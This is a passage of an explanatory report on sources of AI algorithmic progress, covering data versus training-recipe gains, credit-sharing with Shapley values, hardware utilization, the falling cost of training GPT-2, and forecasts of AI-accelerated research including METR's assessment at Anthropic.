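The 3.7-fold gain from better recipes is also less certain than its error bars suggest, as the researchers acknowledge. They tuned mainly the learning rate, whereas OLMo-2's developers had published settings for models of this size. Better settings for the 2019 recipe could shrink the gain. On the other hand, every model used GPT-2's tokenizer, so the figure leaves out any gain from better tokenizers.

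The yearly gain from recipes, 1.24×, is lower than Gundlach's 1.6× for the nanoGPT speedrun. This is unsurprising because speedrun contestants tune for a single target, while Patel and Han took a representative recipe from each year and tested it on other tasks.

### Gains that add in score but do not multiply in compute

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They trained a model with each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, then fitted a formula that gives each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points and adds the two to predict a model's score. The formula explained 88% of the variation in scores.

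If these gains in compute were independent, however, they should multiply to 44×. The joint gain is about 15×, with an error range of roughly 11× to 20×.

One possible reason is that benchmark scores do not rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In the invented example below, a new recipe always adds 2 points and new data always adds 4, so their effects on the score are additive.

| Compute | Old recipe, old data | New recipe only | New data only | Both |
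|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | **40** | 42 | 44 | 46 |
| 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP | 38 | **40** | 42 | 44 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 36 | 38 | **40** | 42 |
| 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 34 | 36 | 38 | **40** |

The old combination needs 10^19 FLOP to score 40. The new recipe alone reaches 40 with a quarter of that compute, the new data alone with a tenth, and both together with a twentieth. The separate gains of 4× and 10× multiply to 40×, but the joint gain is only 20×. It falls short because the old curve is steeper at low compute, so each further drop of 2 points saves less compute than the one before. If the curve were flatter at low compute, as it is when models are barely better than guessing, the joint gain would exceed the product.

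A curve of this kind probably cannot explain the whole shortfall in the real experiment, because it would have to be about six times as steep just below a twelfth of the original compute as it is near the top. Some of the shortfall is more likely to come from a real overlap between better data and better recipes, or from noise.

The 88% does not rule out such an overlap. Suppose scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A starting score of 30 would then become 35.7 with the new recipe (a 3.7× gain), 40.8 with the new data (12×) and 41.8 with both (15×). Adding the two separate improvements would give 46.5 for both, almost 5 points too high. Yet the best additive formula explains 94% of the variation among these four scores, because the data accounts for most of that variation. A good additive fit is therefore weak evidence that the gains multiply.

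Because the gains from the new data and the new recipe overlap, data's share of the credit depends on which is changed first. If Patel and Han measured each separate gain with the other component at its 2019 version, changing the data first gives 12×, and the new recipe then adds about 1.25×. Changing the recipe first gives 3.7×, and the new data then adds about 4×. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain in the first order and 52% in the second.

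A similar overlap would affect other estimates. Gundlach suggests that including gains from data and its better use would raise the speedrun's total from about 30× to around 300×, or 2.2× a year, assuming the two gains multiply.

### Larger models and other tests

Patel and Han trained models with about a thousandth of the compute of a 10^22 FLOP run, and they think data quality may matter less at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so poor text displaces something more useful, whereas a large model can absorb much more text, including some of low quality.

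Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, under 2% of the pool it came from. Training on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B did, would take about four passes through DCLM-Baseline. Patel and Han note that repeating a dataset dozens of times gives worse results than using a larger one of lower average quality. They add that companies train some leading models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, which makes the shortage worse.

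Scale could also increase the measured gain from data. A run of 10^22 FLOP at the Chinchilla ratio needs about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. At that budget, the newer datasets would have an advantage in size as well as quality. Li and colleagues still found a clear benefit from filtering when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, though they had added code and mathematics to the text. The model scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.2% for Llama 3 8B, which was trained with 6.6 times as much compute.

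Small experiments probably undervalue better recipes too. Many innovations keep training stable or make long passages and large clusters practical, and these help little when a model is already easy to train. Patel and Han give this as one reason their joint rate of 1.57× a year is about half the usual estimate of 3×.

The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. The Pile may have done badly because patents and code are little help with multiple-choice questions about everyday English. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline did less well at code and mathematics, so a programming test could rank the datasets differently. The 12× gain on OLMES therefore does not measure how much compute better data saves in general.

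### Data quality and data use

Gundlach accepts that changes involving data have saved a lot of compute, but doubts that text quality explains most of the saving. His evidence comes from Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. OpenAI seems to have trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. For the smallest GPT-2, he needed fewer than 10 billion, a saving of about 10×.

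But OpenAI probably reached its 100 billion tokens by going through the same text about ten times, and it probably did not split compute between parameters and data in the best way. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently on text of the same quality by using more of it, going through it only once, and choosing the right split. He guesses that better data quality alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4. Even that may be too high for general ability, because FineWeb-Edu may improve HellaSwag scores by resembling the test.

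Patel and Han's result is some evidence against such a low figure. They still found a 12-fold gain even though they chose the best split for each combination and OpenWebText was large enough for a single pass. The two estimates don't cover quite the same thing, since UltraFineWeb is newer than FineWeb-Edu and OLMES is broader than HellaSwag. Steven Byrnes's guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lies between them. He attributes an 8× reduction in the cost of matching GPT-2 to better data and a 5× reduction to better learning algorithms.

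### Synthetic data, expert data and training environments

Most of the datasets in these experiments are selections from the same public web pages. Filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so much, and leading companies now also pay for new data or generate it. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, text written by experts or new sources.

Synthetic data is hard to account for because the usual compute figures leave out the compute used to generate it. Suppose a developer generates a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and uses them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. Generating the tokens takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while training on them takes only 4.2 × 10^22. Counting only the training would understate the compute by a factor of more than four, unless the developer also used the text for many other models. Ho, Denain and colleagues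 warn that this uncounted compute may heavily influence the relationship they found between compute and capability.

Ho considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of Millidge's case, since both can save a great deal of training compute, but he is not convinced that they account for the measured progress. Some studies tried to exclude models that used them and still found very fast progress. He does think better data explains the most recent improvements more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

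Spending figures exist for expert-written data, but no published experiment converts them into an equivalent amount of compute. Such an experiment would require training the same model with and without the data, and the companies that own the data have little reason to publish the result.

Reinforcement learning also makes data and algorithms hard to separate. Models practise tasks in simulated environments, such as copies of shopping websites or file systems. Millidge counts better environments as data and better ways to learn from them as algorithms. But he points out that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretraining on better data had produced models that sometimes succeeded at the tasks. Changing only the algorithm or only the data might have achieved little, in which case neither has a fixed share of the gain for an experiment to measure.

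## How much is owed to compute, hardware and algorithms

The gains from better data and better training recipes overlap, so the share of progress credited to data depends on which of the two a researcher changes first. Dividing progress between better algorithms and more compute is difficult for the same reason. Faster chips add to the difficulty because they make compute cheaper and change which algorithms work well.

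### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

Suppose a developer replaces an old image classifier with one that uses a better algorithm and more compute. The table gives invented accuracies for the four combinations of algorithm and compute.

| | Old compute budget | New compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 60% | 70% |
| New algorithm | 66% | 84% |

Extra compute and a new algorithm together raise accuracy by 24 points. If the developer adds the compute first, accuracy rises by 10 points, and the algorithm then adds 14. If the algorithm comes first, it adds 6 points and the compute then adds 18. Compute therefore accounts for 42% of the gain when it is added first and 75% when it is added second. The new algorithm makes better use of extra compute, so 8 of the 24 points appear only when both are present.

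The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Here compute gets (10 + 18)/2 = 14 points, or 58%, and the algorithm gets (14 + 6)/2 = 10 points, or 42%. The shares always add up to the total, and interchangeable factors get equal shares. With three factors there are six orders to average. Erdil and Besiroglu did this calculation for compute, data and algorithms in image classification.

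Splitting the 8 joint points equally is a convention, and the resulting shares do not measure how much progress would have been lost without one of the factors. With the old compute budget, accuracy would have risen by 6 points instead of 24. That loss of 18 points is more than the 14 that the Shapley value assigns to compute.

Such interactions are likely in AI. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of its benefit appears only when developers also use more compute.

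### Published splits for vision and language

Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to pairs of well-known image classifiers, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied it to pairs of language models. Both used their fitted formulas to predict results for combinations that nobody had trained, such as 2012 methods with 2022 compute. The table adds the shares for compute and data together.

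| Older model | Newer model | Better algorithms | More compute and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e, a large Vision Transformer | 42% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 66% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 41% | 59% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 19% | 81% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 21% | 79% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 5% | 95% |

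Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithms were roughly as important as compute in computer vision. Across all the pairs they compared, algorithms account for 25 to 70% of the improvement and compute for about 30 to 55%. In language, algorithms account for 5 to 40% and scaling for 60 to 95%.

Part of this contrast comes from how the studies counted data. Erdil and Besiroglu gave extra training images a separate share of up to 28%, while the language study counted extra text as part of compute scaling. If we add compute and data together, scaling has the larger share in the later vision comparisons too.

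In both fields, algorithms account for a smaller share of progress in later comparisons. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because developers increased their compute faster than before, not because algorithmic progress slowed.

These percentages are a poorer guide to the effect of particular inventions than they seem, because both formulas make algorithmic progress depend only on publication date. Each pair of models therefore gets the average progress for the years between them. The move from the LSTM of 2016 to the Transformer of 2018 was one of the largest changes of method in the period, yet the formula attributes 21% to algorithms and 79% to the larger number of parameters. In the last row, GPT-2 appeared soon after the Transformer, so the formula attributes almost nothing to algorithms, regardless of what GPT-2's developers changed.

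Ho and colleagues also point out that the Transformer may have made it worthwhile to use more compute. Some of the credit for scaling would then belong to the architecture.

A simpler calculation uses the growth of the two inputs. The language study compares its 22,000-fold gain from algorithms with a roughly million-fold increase in training compute from 2014 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share is 58%. The million seems to be rounded up, since doubling every six months for nine years gives about 260,000, but that figure would lower the share only to 56%.

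### Methods that only one developer has

Mertens and colleagues separated progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. Across their 809 models, training compute explains 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores and the developer's identity explains 14 to 18%. Nearly half of the variation remains unexplained. Shared progress explains only a few per cent, partly because the models span less than two and a half years.

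The researchers also asked how the best models improved and how small models came to match older, larger ones. The table splits each change in score into contributions measured in log-odds.

| Contribution | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Everything specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
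| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, the score rose from 30% to 85% while compute grew about 5,000-fold. The extra compute alone would have more than explained the improvement. In the second, Nvidia's Minitron 4B slightly outscored Google's Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and company methods contributed about equally. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed for a score of this kind fell almost 8,000-fold.

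The regression adds the contributions together, so the order of substitution makes no difference. Adding them is a modeling assumption, and it rules out methods that help more at larger scale.

The result for the best models also depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, which looks high. The news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, describes 10^27 FLOP as the "staggering" amount that GPT-5 would have needed to continue OpenAI's earlier trend. If GPT-4.5 took a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution from scaling would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1 and the unexplained penalty would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5, but compute would still be the largest contributor.

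### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although the exact amounts are unknown. If so, more training compute cannot explain the improvement between the two models. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

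Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that these techniques could cut the pretraining compute needed for the same capability by about nine tenths. In its example, developers could match a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

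OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and perhaps the training data to do so, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. The decision therefore reflected competition as well as the methods available.

GPT-5 may still have taken more compute to develop. Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If those experiments produced the better post-training methods, some of what looks like algorithmic progress came from using more compute for experiments.

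This case also limits how far the result from Mertens and colleagues extends. They excluded reasoning models, and their data end in March 2025, before GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its compute. Better methods must have contributed much more to those models than to GPT-4.5.

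### Algorithms that suit the chips

So far, "compute" has meant the number of FLOP, whatever machine performs them, but an algorithm's value depends on the machine it runs on. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are an example, because researchers knew how to train them decades before graphics chips made large ones practical.

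The Transformer suited those chips especially well because it can keep their parallel processors busy during training, while a recurrent network can leave many of them idle. A FLOP count doesn't include idle time. Suppose an LSTM needs 10 times as many FLOP as a Transformer to reach the same loss, and runs at 10% of the chip's peak speed while the Transformer runs at 40%. The LSTM then takes 40 times as long to train. The compute-equivalent gain is 10, and the remaining factor of 4 comes from how well the Transformer fits the chip compared with the LSTM.

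FlashAttention also gets more from the same chip, by moving less data between the chip's fast and slow memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a threefold speedup in some set-ups. A commenter on it thinks that figure applies only to the attention calculation and that the benefit is smaller on older chips. If attention took 30% of the training time, making it three times as fast would make the whole run only 1.25 times as fast.

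Low-precision training stores numbers with fewer bits. Recent Nvidia chips can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but developers have to adapt the training method so that rounding errors do not harm the model. Neither the adapted method nor the chip's fast 8-bit arithmetic is of much use without the other. The practical saving can be far smaller than the theoretical one. When Karpathy's nanochat project adopted 8-bit arithmetic in February 2026, its record training time fell from 3.04 to 2.91 hours, though that entry also changed the size of the model.

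### Utilization and very large runs

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak FLOP per second that a training run achieves. It tends to fall as developers connect more chips, because the chips spend more time exchanging data. Much engineering work goes into preventing this. Gundlach describes such work as mainly "enabling", meaning that it makes larger models practical but does not reduce the FLOP they need.

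As Byrnes understands it, the original Transformer could in principle read passages of any length, but beyond a fairly short length its memory demands would have reduced hardware utilization almost to zero. Later versions of attention use much less memory, but comparing them with the original on short passages would miss most of this benefit.

A commenter on Byrnes's post, who drafted the reply with an AI system, listed utilization figures for several large training efforts. They range from 30% on a single chip in 2019 to 55% on 12,000 chips in 2024, with 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. If these figures are right, utilization varied by less than a factor of 2 over six years, even though the number of chips grew from one to 32,000.

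The work that keeps utilization about the same is hard to attribute. It does not show up as progress in a measure of efficiency, yet without it many of the extra chips would have added little. Byrnes prefers to count the result as growth in compute. He also points out that these gains are limited, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and a number takes at least one bit to store. They can make a careless early program many times faster but cannot keep multiplying efficiency year after year.

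Changes in utilization can also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. When Erdil and Besiroglu had to infer compute from training time, they often assumed 30% utilization. If the true figure had risen from 20% to 40% over the period they studied, they would have overstated the compute of the oldest models and understated that of the newest. Better use of chips would then have looked like a twofold gain from algorithms among the models whose compute they estimated this way.

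### The falling cost of GPT-2

In the nanoGPT speedrun, most of the time saved seems to come from using fewer FLOP. But Gundlach notes that the contest began in 2024 with software that was already highly optimised, so it provides little evidence about earlier gains in utilization. To estimate those, he used the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it in 2019, and Karpathy has since matched it twice. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes the first attempt, and Karpathy's post *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* describes the second.

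| Run | Hardware | Price per hour | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 devices | $256 | 168 | about $43,000 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs | $28 | 24 | $672 |
| Karpathy, January 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 GPUs | about $24 | 3.04 | $73 |

The total cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, puts this at 2.5× a year, a halving time of about 9 months. That is close to the best-known estimates of algorithmic progress, but only by coincidence, because it also includes cheaper hardware.

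Gundlach divides the fall in cost over the first five years into three parts. The price of a FLOP at peak speed fell about 10-fold. Karpathy used about a third as many FLOP, because he had better text and did not repeat it. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to better utilization and other savings that a FLOP count doesn't include.

His hardware figure is probably too high. It uses a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100, which the chip reaches only with 8-bit arithmetic or a special mode that skips some calculations. The peak for ordinary 16-bit training is about half that. The number of FLOP in the original run is also uncertain, because OpenAI did not say how many passes the run made through its training text. Gundlach assumes 10, while Epoch AI's database uses 20. The table shows how much these choices matter.

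| Source of the saving, 2019 to 2024 | Gundlach's estimate | 16-bit peak speed | 16-bit peak speed and 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 10× | 5.4× | 5.4× |
| Fewer FLOP | 3× | 3.3× | 6.7× |
| Utilization and other savings | 2.25× | 3.6× | 1.8× |

The total hardly changes between columns because the costs are known. If OpenAI used more FLOP in the same 168 hours, its chips must have run at higher utilization, so a larger saving in FLOP means a smaller gain in utilization. Gundlach warns that his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the gain from utilization could be negligible or fairly large.

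The fall from $672 to $73 is easier to interpret, because Karpathy used the same kind of chip both times. The hourly price fell by a factor of only about 1.2, while the training time fell by a factor of 7.9, so almost all of the saving came from better methods, data and software. However, the two runs had slightly different targets. Gundlach judges the 2024 run by its HellaSwag score, while Karpathy judged the 2026 run by the core set of 22 tests from *DataComp-LM*.

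Byrnes suggests a possible division of the whole 600-fold fall:

- 6× from cheaper hardware
- 5× from better learning algorithms
- 2.5× from software optimisation
- 8× from better data

He calculated the hardware figure from Epoch AI's estimate that FLOP per dollar rises 30% a year. It agrees well with the rental prices above, which imply a factor of 6.3 at the 16-bit peak speed. He guessed the other three figures to see whether his account of algorithmic progress could fit the total, and says he did not check them in detail. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 28% of the saving in his breakdown and data for 33%.

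Dollar costs also depend on the terms of the rental. Nanochat later reduced the training time to about two hours, which costs $48. The same run costs closer to $15 on spare capacity that the provider can withdraw at any time, a threefold saving that involves no technical progress.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

AI companies can measure their own gains far better than outsiders can, but they publish few figures. One exception is the estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that gains are about 4× a year. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei calls an improvement a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a developer can reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers, many of about 1.2×, some of about 2×, and occasionally one of about 10×.

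Amodei compares his 4× estimate with the 1.68× a year that his team published in 2020, which is equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. He thinks progress has sped up since then, and adds that the older figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". His examples are in dollars. He includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the same chips, and says new generations of hardware have the same effect. The 4× may therefore measure more than a fall in FLOP.

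Byrnes objects that this could count some gains twice. In his example, a company has 60% utilization, buys more chips, and sees utilization drop to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company might record their work as a 1.5-fold gain. If it had tripled its chips, a forecaster who multiplied the two figures would get a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute, but the real increase would be only threefold.

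The same can happen with low-precision arithmetic. If engineers adapt a training method to a new chip's faster arithmetic and cut costs by a factor of 1.3, the company may call that an algorithmic gain, although an outside analyst has already counted it in the chip's higher peak speed.

Byrnes suspects double counting because the total seems implausible to him. At 4× a year, seven years of progress would multiply efficiency by about 16,000. But Amodei gives 4× as the current rate, and commenters point out that earlier progress may have been slower. Byrnes replies that Amodei's passage still implies a gain of at least 3,000×, far more than he can explain by known improvements to learning algorithms. He allows that Amodei may also be including better data or methods for handling long texts.

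Byrnes, who raises this objection, has never trained a large language model, acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about the subject, and says he is still confused about what the estimate includes. His examples show how double counting could happen, but they are not evidence that Anthropic does it.

The figure also needs no correction as a measure of how quickly the cost of a given capability falls for a company like Anthropic. The error arises only when someone multiplies it by a growth rate for compute that already includes better chips or stable utilization. If hardware prices accounted for a factor of 1.3 a year within the 4×, the rest would be about 3.1× a year. That correction is modest for one year but compounds to a factor of 6 over seven years.

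Because of this ambiguity, the estimate gives other studies weaker independent support. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho cites Amodei as one reason he believes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year. Amodei's figure supports that conclusion only to the extent that it measures savings in FLOP.

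## Forecasts of future algorithmic progress

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra forecast when a developer could first afford to train transformative AI. In her "biological anchors" report, she estimated the compute such a system would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and projected how quickly effective compute would grow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200% (3×) a year.

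Cotra assumed a gain of 30% a year, which corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown, had found a faster rate in image classification, with a halving time of 16 months, or 1.7× a year. She chose a slower rate because image classification is a narrow task with a clear benchmark that researchers can optimise directly, whereas nobody could yet test methods on a transformative system. She wrote that she had spent less time on this assumption than on any other main part of her model.

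Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target, but Erdil and Besiroglu's results for similarly easy targets cast doubt on that explanation. Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for part of the error, since the unadjusted 1.7× a year would have been much closer to 3×.

In a comparison that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, John Crox puts the growth of training compute at 3.6× a year and algorithmic progress at 3×, which together increase effective compute almost 11-fold a year. With Cotra's 1.3× for algorithms, it would grow only 4.7-fold. A trillionfold increase would take about 12 years at the first rate and 18 at the second.

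By the same arithmetic, correcting that assumption would shorten a 30-year forecast to about 20 years. That roughly 10-year difference would explain about half of the error, which Astral Codex Ten estimates at 20 years. The calculation assumes constant growth rates, and the size of the error is a judgement because nobody has yet built the system Cotra was forecasting. Cotra also left out the growing length of training runs, which raised compute further.

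Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model accounted for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Forecasts that include this effect require an estimate of how much progress an increase in research produces.

### Returns to research effort

A common model makes algorithmic efficiency depend on all the research done so far:

A = k × S^r

A is efficiency, S is cumulative research effort, k is a constant and r measures the returns to research. Doubling S multiplies A by 2^r.

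| r | Efficiency gain from doubling total effort | Total effort needed to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 4× |
| 1 | 2× | 2× |
| 2 | 4× | 1.4× |

Steady progress has required growing research effort. If annual effort stayed the same, yearly progress would slow at any value of r, because each year's research would add a smaller percentage to the cumulative total.

This changes if AI systems do the research and better algorithms let them do more of it. Suppose doubling efficiency also doubles the research these systems do each month on the same chips. The table shows how long four successive doublings would take if the first took eight months.

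| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 5.7 months | 4 months | 2.8 months |

When r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but the AI systems work twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time. With no more people or chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. When r is 2, the model predicts an unlimited number of doublings within about 27 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point.

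### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) estimates r from past growth rates. When both effort and efficiency grow steadily, r is the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume both grow about 3× a year, so r is 1. The figure for effort is rough, because AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

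In the simple model, doubling efficiency doubles research effort. The paper tests this assumption using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A regression of index scores on training compute implies that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, progress would sustain itself if those 4.5 points doubled research effort, which would require each point to raise effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' actual productivity rises about 9% for each point a model gains in score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% per point over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too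 high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends on the estimate of past algorithmic progress. The table shows the same calculation with other published rates, with effort still growing 3× a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Source | r | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 0.4 | about 40% |
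| 2.5× | Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | Ho's judgement for all training | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows 10× a year, the requirement falls below the estimated 9%, and the feedback would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also have grown faster than 3× a year recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort and efficiency had both grown 10× a year, r would again be 1.

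The 15% may also be too low, because a regression of scores on compute probably overstates the effect of compute by including some of the benefit of better methods. If doubling effective compute adds fewer than 4.5 points, each point has to raise research effort by more than 15%.

### Limits on faster research

AI systems can write code and propose experiments, but running the experiments still takes compute. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, mostly experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and can partly replace experiments, ten times as much labour raises total effort by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra labour adds nothing once the chips are fully used. Whitfill and Wu tried to determine which case is closer to the truth, but their results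 were inconclusive.

The simple model also assumes that a hundred researchers can do in one year what one researcher does in a hundred. But researchers duplicate each other's work and have to wait for one result before planning the next experiment. The economist Charles Jones's model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues build on, allows for this by raising the number of researchers to a power. If the power is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make discoveries only 3.2 times as fast. Past estimates of r partly include this effect, but they come from a period when effort grew gradually. A sudden increase in the number of AI researchers would give them less time to build on each other's results.

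Past gains also came largely from methods that work best in large training runs, so progress could slow if training compute stopped growing.

AI may also improve some parts of training much faster than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run then uses 55% as much compute, a gain of 1.8×. Even if the first process needed no compute, the gain could not exceed 2× until someone improved the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

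METR found diminishing returns when it gave AI agents larger budgets to speed up nanoGPT training. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at higher spending. This evidence comes from one heavily optimised task, and a newer model might plateau at a higher budget.

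### Signs of acceleration

AI has already made some research work faster, although most estimates of the gain come from the people using it. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest figures of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated their gains.

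Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

AI can also help decide what research to do next. In a comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

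Automating work on data could add to these gains. For example, AI systems could help design new training environments. If better data accounts for much of past progress, as Millidge argues, automating data work may matter more than automating the search for new architectures.

Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This can speed up capability growth even if research gets no more productive, but it depends on customers, investors and sites for data centres.

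### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, where they reviewed internal data on compute, training and unreleased models, and interviewed employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

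Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes a finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times, and adding newer, unreleased models raised the figure.

The confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later growth look faster. Another possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than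 other companies do.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Employees using the newest internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the whole company. The gap between 12× and 2× is a reason to be cautious about the surveys behind other estimates.

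Outsiders cannot check most of the assessment because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

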